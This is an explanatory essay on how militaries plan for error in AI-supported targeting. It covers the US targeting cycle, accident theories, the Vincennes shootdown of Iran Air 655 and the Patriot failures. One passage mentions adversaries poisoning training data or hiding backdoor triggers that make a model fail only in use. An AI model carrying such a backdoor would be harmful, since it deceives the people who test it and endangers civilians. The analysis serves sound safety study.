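# Planning for error, accidents and unforeseen harm in military AI used for targeting

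## How targeting works and how militaries plan for error

Targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the results. People doing this work sometimes misread images, rely on outdated addresses or mistake their own troops for the enemy. Armed forces have long expected such errors and plan for them with training, second checks, protected areas and investigations. They now also use artificial intelligence to find, rank or describe possible targets for the people who decide. Whether the existing planning still works for this software matters most to the civilians and soldiers whom a wrong strike would kill. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reminded a wide public of that danger. Targeting errors can also affect the course of a war. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the Pentagon's manual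 on developing targets contains a warning in bold type that careless work can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

The phrase "planning for error, accidents, and novel harm" comes from *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Brookings commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton. Atherton argued that armed forces should prepare for AI's mistakes as they have learned to prepare for human ones.

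### AI decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to find, rank, describe or recommend targets while a person formally decides. Computerized decision aids are decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules, and the same input always yields the same output. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and their users often cannot see how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and her colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which is disputed.

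An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on, so a false identification can kill directly. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that decision support leads to harm indirectly, because a person must first believe the false output and then act on it. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the software's output. An operator who approves every recommendation has in effect turned a decision support system into an autonomous weapon. Rules still tend to follow the formal distinction between the two, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support.

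### One target, from database to strike

In an invented example, an enemy army keeps drone engines in a warehouse on the edge of a river town, across a narrow lane from a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, divides the work on such a target into six phases, which may overlap or repeat. Other armies divide the work differently, but the tasks are similar.

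The joint force commander begins the targeting cycle by setting objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and by naming anyone else who may approve targets. Here the objective might be to cut the enemy's supply of drones. AI plays little part in this step so far, and Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting objectives more an aspiration than a reality.

Target development comes next. An analyst enters the warehouse in a database under its own identification code and opens an electronic folder for the evidence. Several kinds of AI can contribute to that folder, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that they must be distinguished because each fails differently. Object-detection models pick out vehicles, weapons or aircraft in images and video. Data-fusion systems combine many feeds. For example, MetaConstellation, from the American company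 Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says it alerts users when conditions they have chosen are met. Vendors also advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting reports and briefings.

A detection model might count lorries at the warehouse's loading dock, a fusion system might link them to intercepted calls, and a language model might turn both into a paragraph describing a drone depot. But the lorries could be delivering flour, the calls could concern a different warehouse, and the paragraph could present a guess from the analyst's notes as fact.

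Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the manual that Aftergood described, the analyst must also draw an outline tightly around the target facility to exclude neighbouring objects. The graphic that shows the precise aimpoints must carry the date of the image, the cut-off date for the information, and identifiers for the analyst who measured the coordinates and the one who checked them. These clerical safeguards help a later reader notice problems such as an out-of-date image.

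There are two further checks, vetting and validation. Target vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, including whether the warehouse is really used as described in the folder. Vetting is optional, and the commander requests it where the risk of misjudging a building's function is high or where soldiers and civilians may both use the building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overstretch the intelligence agencies' analysts. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if an agency has doubts. Validation, which a board usually carries out, tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when force is allowed). A board can apply these tests correctly to the warehouse while relying on a folder that is wrong. Staff separately maintain the no-strike list of protected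 places, which should include the clinic.

The warehouse is then ranked against other targets on a list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which software produces the ranking and attaches to each entry a confidence level, the sources and a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. The order of the list determines which buildings busy people look at.

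In the third phase, specialists choose weapons and estimate their effects. AI can also generate the pairings of aircraft and munitions. Trained and certified staff normally produce the collateral damage estimate. US doctrine forbids basing the decision on the casualty estimate alone, and if the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list, largely on the basis of staff briefings that condense the folders. A language model is an obvious tool for this condensing, but doubts recorded in a folder can be lost at this step.

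The steps so far are deliberate targeting, in which targets are developed in advance. In the fifth phase, the aircrew and its controllers plan and fly the mission. They must confirm that the warehouse is at the location in the folder and is still used for the purpose that led the commander to approve it as a target. If the lorries drive off with the engines that morning, the staff switch to dynamic targeting, which is for targets that they find or change during operations. It follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but the crew may have less detail about the target, and a single aircraft with sensors and weapons can complete most of the steps with a much shorter approval process. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, an analyst learns that a target is about to move and asks the software for new options using only the aircraft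 already overhead. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must quickly weigh the chance of escape against the added danger to civilians.

The sixth phase is assessment. Analysts establish whether the weapon hit, what it damaged, what harm it did nearby and whether to strike again. AI can help by detecting damage in new images. Much of this effort goes into finding out whether the strike worked, so burning down a warehouse as planned can look like a success even if the warehouse held only flour and was targeted by mistake.

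People make every formal decision in this sequence, but software may have found the building, linked the evidence about it, ranked it and written the summary before the commander considers it.

### Error, accident, near miss and novel harm

An error is a wrong judgement, record or action by a person or a machine, whether or not it causes harm. If a target folder lists a flour store as a drone depot, the entry is an error from the day it is written, even if nobody attacks the building for years. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and it usually takes several errors together. For example, a crew might bomb the flour store because the entry was wrong, nobody requested vetting, and the crew had no time for a second look. If the crew had seen sacks of flour and turned back, this would have been a near miss, which is an error caught before it causes harm. Harm that a commander foresaw and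 accepted, such as expected casualties at a clinic, is not an accident.

Novel harm comes from a kind of failure that planners had not met before and did not provide for. Out-of-date photographs are a familiar problem, but a language model inventing a source for the folder was a novel failure until planners heard of it. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher whom Atherton quotes in the Brookings commentary, wants policymakers to separate failures they know are possible from failures they have not imagined, partly so that they can estimate an operation's risk more honestly.

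### Five tasks of planning for error

Planning for error involves expecting some rate of errors, making them less likely, limiting their effects, detecting and stopping them, and investigating them to revise the plan. Ordinary weapons practice has examples of all five.

Gunners expect their shells to scatter. They choose the weapon and the number of rounds using the circular error probable, the radius around the aimpoint within which half the rounds fall. US planners similarly estimate the chance that a weapon will reach the target, allowing for defences, weather and breakdowns. They have far less practice in estimating the chance that the target has been misidentified, for example that a warehouse has been mistaken for a depot. The confidence level beside an entry on an AI-ranked target list can be used to estimate this chance only if somebody has checked how often entries marked, say, 90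 per cent turn out to be right.

To make friendly fire less likely, air forces fit aircraft with identification friend or foe transponders, which answer a coded radio query. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is only weak evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can break or a crew can leave it off. Operators therefore need other evidence before they shoot. Similarly, a no-strike list protects a clinic that is on it, but a building's absence from the list does not show that the building is a lawful target.

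Some measures limit the harm from an error whatever its cause. On a firing range, safety staff work out how far rounds, fragments and ricochets could travel and keep people out of that whole area, so that a badly aimed shot falls on empty ground. In the field, a commander can declare a restricted fire area, where units may not exceed stated limits on firing without permission from the headquarters that set them. Such measures are the best suited to novel harm because nobody has to predict why a shot might go wrong. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses whose work the Brookings commentary draws on, similarly argues that particular AI errors are hard to foresee, but that the bad outcomes fall into a modest number of categories that planners can prepare for. He also suggests letting machines bear more of the risk. An uncrewed aircraft can wait, or fly closer for a better look,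 when a crew in danger might feel they had to shoot.

To detect and stop an error, someone needs both the information to recognize it and the authority to interrupt. On army ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, regardless of rank. Dynamic targeting has a comparable rule. If sensors lose the lorries, the staff will probably have to fix their position again, and perhaps find them again, before going on. An AI system needs a similar recognized signal that sends the staff back a step, and people who can use it without being punished.

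Militaries could handle the last task the way they handle faulty ammunition. Manufacturers mark ammunition by production lot, and after a shell malfunctions, the army can suspend the whole lot until investigators know why. AI models similarly come in versions, so a force that records which version contributed to each target folder can recheck every target a faulty version affected. Without those records, it can correct the folder that led to the bad strike but will have trouble finding the others that version contributed to.

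### Two theories of accidents

Even a force that did all this well might not avoid serious accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last, with little slack for noticing a fault and recovering. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the character of the system, not because they happen often. He added that new safeguards can make things worse, since each is one more part to interact with the others.

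Deliberate targeting is complex but fairly loosely coupled. Target folders wait for boards to review them, so an officer with a doubt may have days to raise it. Dynamic targeting has much less slack. Perrow's theory implies that AI should make both more dangerous, because a single data feed may now supply the detection, the ranking and the damage estimate, and because armed forces buy these systems largely to shorten the time between steps. The theory predicts accidents that are not on any list of failure modes, most likely in dynamic targeting. It gives little reason to expect that having a second AI model check the first will prevent them, and deliberately keeping some delay in the process would do more.

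Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started instead from the observation that some organizations do dangerous, complicated work for years with remarkably few accidents. They studied air traffic control, electricity supply and US aircraft carriers to find out how. These high-reliability organizations train constantly, use overlapping checks, encourage people to report their own mistakes and give authority to whoever knows most at the moment. Even a very junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt flying. Under this theory, accidents in AI-supported targeting can stay rare if analysts keep the skill to do the work unaided, routinely challenge the AI's outputs and report near misses.

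The two theories disagree about redundancy because its benefit depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose that two officers check each folder and that each misses one bad entry in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad entry in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same outdated image, whatever misleads one will mislead the other, and as many as one in ten can get past both, even though the organization chart shows two checks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they all depend on the same faulty thing.

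Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of alarming near misses and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. But the same near miss can support either theory, because it can be read as a safeguard working or as luck. The conditions for high reliability look hard to meet in targeting, chiefly because a targeting staff may never learn who was in the building, whereas a carrier crew sees at once when a landing goes wrong.

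### How an AI error may differ from a human one

The plainest difference is scale. Suppose that one nomination in fifty is wrong. Analysts who produce ten nominations a week will add a wrong one about every five weeks. If software lets them produce a hundred a week, they will add two wrong ones every week at the same error rate. Even if the error rate improved somewhat, the people who vet targets would still have ten times as many folders to read.

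Speed makes this worse because, as Blanchard and Bruun note, faster decisions allow more attacks in quick succession and allow attacks before better information about a target arrives. When an analyst takes a week to finish a target folder, colleagues have that time to object to any mistakes.

Errors can also be correlated across users. Two analysts with different training and habits will often make different mistakes, and one may catch the other's, but two headquarters that run the same model on the same data will tend to make the same mistake. Checks that look independent can therefore share a common-cause failure. A shared database with an old entry creates the same problem without any AI. AI adds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Officers who review the software's work are no longer independent checks if they share that tendency.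 Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be strongest where a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and people are working fast, and they worry that repeated deference will erode the skills an independent check depends on.

It is also hard to establish why a learning system produced an output, or to tell in advance when it will fail. A human analyst cannot always explain a hunch either, but a colleague can question her, learn what she looked at and judge how far to trust her next time. A language model will answer questions about its conclusion, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the conclusion.

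AI systems are also prone to fail on inputs unlike those they were built for, and they can do so with no outward sign. A model that has never seen a flour warehouse with military lorries outside may assign it to the closest category from its training, where a person might find the scene odd and ask someone. An enemy has good reason to supply unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list false sensor signals, corrupted training data, and hidden tampering that lets a model work normally in tests but fail when a trigger appears in use. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than a record from the field. But a force that waits for field evidence may have to get it from failures in its own strikes.

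## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and displays. Aegis had no machine learning in 1988, but it worked as a decision-support system. It gathered and displayed information about aircraft, and the captain decided whether to shoot. Aegis also recorded the data in its computers second by second, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with the data available to them, which is rarely possible after a targeting error.

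The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) relies mainly on those recordings. Most writers call it the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The U.S. military was investigating its own error, and the investigators had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage.

### Seven minutes

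The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The gunboats had been challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and at about 06:15 Greenwich time one group fired at the cruiser's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery approached the boats, obtained permission to engage and opened fire at 06:43. While fighting, the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas in late June, there had been intelligence warnings of unusual action over the 4 July weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark.

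At 06:47 Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The identification supervisor checked an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late and matched no scheduled departure. Its transponder was answering in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use.

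The crew began radio warnings at 06:49. Within about a minute the identification supervisor saw a momentary reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens. Several people believed that the signals-intelligence room had also reported an F-14, though the man on duty there denied it. At about the same time a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the captain and his staff run a battle.

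At 06:51 the captain's senior adviser on air defence told the regional commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and closing, and that the Vincennes would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Another officer saw its altitude slowly rising, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

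The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at 06:52. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would fit a fighter. At about 06:53:45, with the aircraft some 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was calling out its movements, began to report that it was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later, at 06:54:05. The missiles struck the airliner at 06:54:43, when it was at 13,500 feet, still climbing, and inside its assigned airway.

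The crew had sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty judged that the pilots were probably not monitoring the international frequency because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The warnings there were addressed to an "unknown aircraft" and gave a course, speed and altitude, which he thought too ambiguous for pilots to be sure which aircraft the ship meant. The task force's arrival briefing had told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, but Rogers and his staff still counted the silence as a sign of hostility.

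### The origin of the F-14 label

Some later writers attribute the error to the machine. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter's icon, and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shooting down. She adds that the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of an airliner.

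The evidence in the Fogarty report indicates that people, rather than the Aegis system, misidentified the airliner at every step: one operator entered "assumed enemy", another announced an F-14, and another typed the tag. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner, and they held the same Mode III code for it throughout the flight. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as capable of identifying an aircraft's type. The ship's radar operators also had no means of telling a large aircraft from a small one.

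The equipment helped to create the false label. The identification supervisor read transponder replies on a separate indicator, which covered only one area at a time. When he selected the departing aircraft, the indicator was covering the area around Bandar Abbas. The aircraft's symbol then moved towards the ship, but the coverage area had to be moved by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II reply. Nobody could confirm the source, but this is a more plausible origin for the label than a computer's misjudgement. It would mean that the operator made a mistake and that the design made the mistake easy to make.

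After the F-14 announcement, the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the "F-14" tag stayed on the large screen. It looked the same as a well-founded identification, and nothing on the screen showed that it rested on a brief reply that the coordinator had been unable to obtain again.

Automation bias, which researchers have since demonstrated in experiments, is therefore a poor description of the main error. The crew did trust an instrument reading too readily, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft's type, so they had no such identification to defer to. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in the ship's command and decision computers, which is nearly the opposite of Crootof's view.

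### The reports of a descent

In 1988 most people read the investigation as clearing the machine and faulting its operators. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described overwrought sailors who misread radar data under the pressure of combat. Strong evidence supports the first part of that reading, that the data were sound. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both showed a steady climb, and witnesses from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also reported one. The Vincennes itself was broadcasting the correct altitudes. Its warnings gave 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and its automatic data link reported 12,500 moments after Rogers turned the key.

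The crew remembered something different. The U.S. Department of Defense report allows a comparison at several distances:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis recording (feet) | Altitude an operator later recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The same man gave the first and last of these recollections, which together describe a descent of about 4,200 feet when the aircraft had climbed about 4,500. The figure of 7,800 feet recurs in the testimony, and Fogarty traced one operator's memory of it to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling through that height. Some of the testimony about a descent may therefore describe the fall after the shooting. The Pentagon's first public statements repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times'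 *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's early description of an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing.

The second part of the usual explanation, that the crew misread the data because of stress, is plausible but less certain, because the evidence for it is expert opinion formed after the event. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or mixed up range and altitude on his display. He also called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced that an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously alter incoming information to fit that belief. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found this the most reasonable explanation.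 Crowe called the altitude error by far the most puzzling of the day and noted that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports with the recordings.

The crew of the Vincennes may also have read data for the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number changed. Warships share their radar pictures over a data link, which gives every aircraft a four-digit number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. The Sides reported it as 4131, and Aegis correctly matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would then have seen the strike aircraft's course, speed and height.

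Fogarty concluded that no "crossover" had occurred, because the link had never carried two aircraft under the number 4131. That finding does not rule out a person selecting 4474 out of habit, and the recordings show that one operator selected that number for five seconds at 06:52. The speed on that track was 448 knots. After the shooting, the Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner never exceeded about 385 before it was hit. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but there is no evidence that the operator passed the figures on, and the same readout would have put the aircraft 110 miles away, which should have exposed the mistake. The recordings also could not capture what Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the tactical action officer selected on their own consoles. A mix-up over the reused number is therefore possible but unproven.

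The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was unidentified, closing and silent, and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. The timing partly supports both views. The ship announced its intention to shoot at 06:51, well before the coordinator reported a descent, but Rogers then let the aircraft come closer than the distance he had set and fired only after those reports began.

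### Why nobody caught the error

The combat information centre had four screens, each 42 inches square, but none could show altitude in real time. An aircraft's altitude appeared only as figures on a small panel at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his panel, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His own large display was focused on the gunboats. He could see a symbol tagged "F-14" moving towards his ship, but his only information about its altitude came from the voices in his headset.

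Those reports had a common source, the coordinator. He feared that the officers would forget the aircraft during the fight with the boats, so he reported it in every gap on the circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. The air-defence adviser passed the reports to Rogers as fact without looking at the panel on his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. Three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. This is a common-cause failure in a team, because several people appeared to confirm the descent but may all have been repeating one man.

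Rogers had also unintentionally weakened a check. For operations in the Gulf, he put the senior adviser, who also had to speak to the regional commander by radio, in charge of air defence. A less experienced officer filled the ship's regular air-defence post and worked largely as a console operator. In the last two minutes, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorize the missiles, and another operator sent the same request more than twenty times. The officer was struggling too much with his console to question a report about altitude.

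On the USS Sides, people looking at the same aircraft saw it climbing, and some identified it as a regular airline flight. The ship's captain judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His judgement shows that the available data could support the right conclusion. It does not show that his crew was better, because his ship was not under attack by gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it. The investigators' timeline contains no message that passed his judgement to the Vincennes.

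Aegis would have scored well on any test of radar accuracy that morning, but the accurate figure was in small print on side panels, the mistaken label was on the large screen, and the crew expected an attack. Similarly, an AI system may correctly note civilian activity at a building, but people can miss the note if it is three pages into a target folder whose first line reads "drone depot". Designers can put the evidence against a label beside the label, together with the name of the person or program that supplied it. Commanders can require someone to read the original figure aloud before an irreversible step. Crowe proposed much the same for the Vincennes, saying that the air-defence officers should have confirmed or rejected any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire.

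### What the Navy changed

The Pentagon found no culpable conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer was faulted for failing to verify the information he gave Rogers. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file shows that the defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure he had issued.

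Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider changing the large screens to show altitude, and find a way for the identification indicator to follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe suggested that the screens might also display "ascending" or "descending", and asked for wider work on how Aegis presented urgent information. Fogarty also wanted crews to practise among civil traffic, for example by flying some target drones on airliners' flight profiles during live missile exercises. The Vincennes had trained near busy airspace in the Philippines in May 1988, but its crew had told attackers from other aircraft mainly by a coded transponder mode that identifies friendly forces. That mode is little help in telling an enemy fighter from an enemy country's airliner. Crist said he would correct the order to assume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy.

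The defence secretary approved the recommendations, with his senior officers' amendments, and sent them to the Navy for action. His documented approval is not evidence that particular ships received new displays or that the displays worked, so claims that the Navy fixed the Aegis screens need separate proof.

The Navy later set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. Researchers put naval teams through simulated air-defence problems in a laboratory version of a combat information centre. They varied the workload and how ambiguous the contacts were, and could also degrade individual sensors. They recorded each person's actions to see what kinds of error occurred.

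Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that in baseline tests using demanding coastal peacekeeping scenarios, experienced decision-makers were "not well served" by the systems then in use. This counts against blaming the Vincennes error on one badly prepared crew. The team built a prototype with six display modules, designed around two ways officers reason, by recognizing a familiar pattern and by building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. The displays combined data that officers would otherwise have had to collect and remember. A display of this kind could have shown Rogers that the airliner was climbing, though it could also make a wrong explanation look more coherent.

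Researchers developed training alongside the displays. McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive, self-paced shipboard trainer that taught the facts and procedures needed for tactical decisions. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe plans to use the programme's last phase to study how to combine training with decision support. The prototype was still under study a decade after the shooting, when Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, examined how easily people could use it. These papers document experiments, a working prototype and a trainer, but showing that TADMUS made crews at sea less likely to shoot down an airliner would require evidence from ships in service. Such evidence is hard to gather because a crew seldom comes close to making this mistake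 and may not find out when it has.

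## The Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003

When the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed in 1991 and 2003, its computer was wrong and its crews had little chance to find out, whereas in the shooting down of Flight 655 the ship's computers had the right altitude and the crew were mistaken about it. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

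A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them largely by how they fly. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot, so it works much like a decision-support system. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but Patriot crews, like users of AI targeting software, had to judge a machine's label quickly and with little other evidence.

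### The clock error at Dhahran

The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the 1991 failure to the way the battery handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992). When the radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the type of ballistic missile Iraq was firing, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from that region, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it.

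The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost some precision. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds in each tenth of a second.

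A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying that number by the error gives about 0.34 seconds, and GAO calculated the shift of the gate at several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

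The distances are the clock error multiplied by a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The battery would have lost the missile at either speed. A target should be in the middle of the gate, so a shift of half the gate's length puts it at the edge, where the system can no longer track it. Israeli data had shown a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent at about 20 hours and 250 per cent at 100.

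On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. Its computer searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud, and the battery did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 people. Another 97 were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

### A warning without a number

The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, stay a few hours in each place and shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf it stood in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The clock error had mattered little in the Patriot's original role, but its effect grew with running time and target speed.

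American commanders had little data on how the system was performing, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and they declined to attach portable ones for fear of causing an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. Officials there assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time, so they considered the Israeli case atypical. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

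On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said that new software was on its way. It did not specify how long was too long. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, but they had not calculated that time from the Israeli data, which would have taken only a simple proportion. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime air and ground transport took time to arrange.

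Restarting the system reset the clock to zero, took 60 to 90 seconds and needed no new software. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift near 20 per cent. The crew could not tell from the message they got whether it was safe to run the system for 30 hours, or for 100. A warning that an AI model is "less reliable in unfamiliar terrain" can have the same weakness, because a targeting team cannot act on it without knowing which terrain counts as unfamiliar and what to do there.

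The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the barracks, because a battery can track a missile and still miss it.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight.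 The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The criteria also included a missing transponder reply. The lack of a reply to the Patriot crew's query was therefore weak confirmation, because the computer had already counted it when classifying the aircraft as a missile.

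Other means of identification failed for separate reasons. The Tornado should have answered the battery's encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but its transponder had a fault. The most likely cause was a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying without a working transponder but did not know they needed it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would probably not have answered in either mode.

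The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes, and that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards at once, a common-cause failure. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

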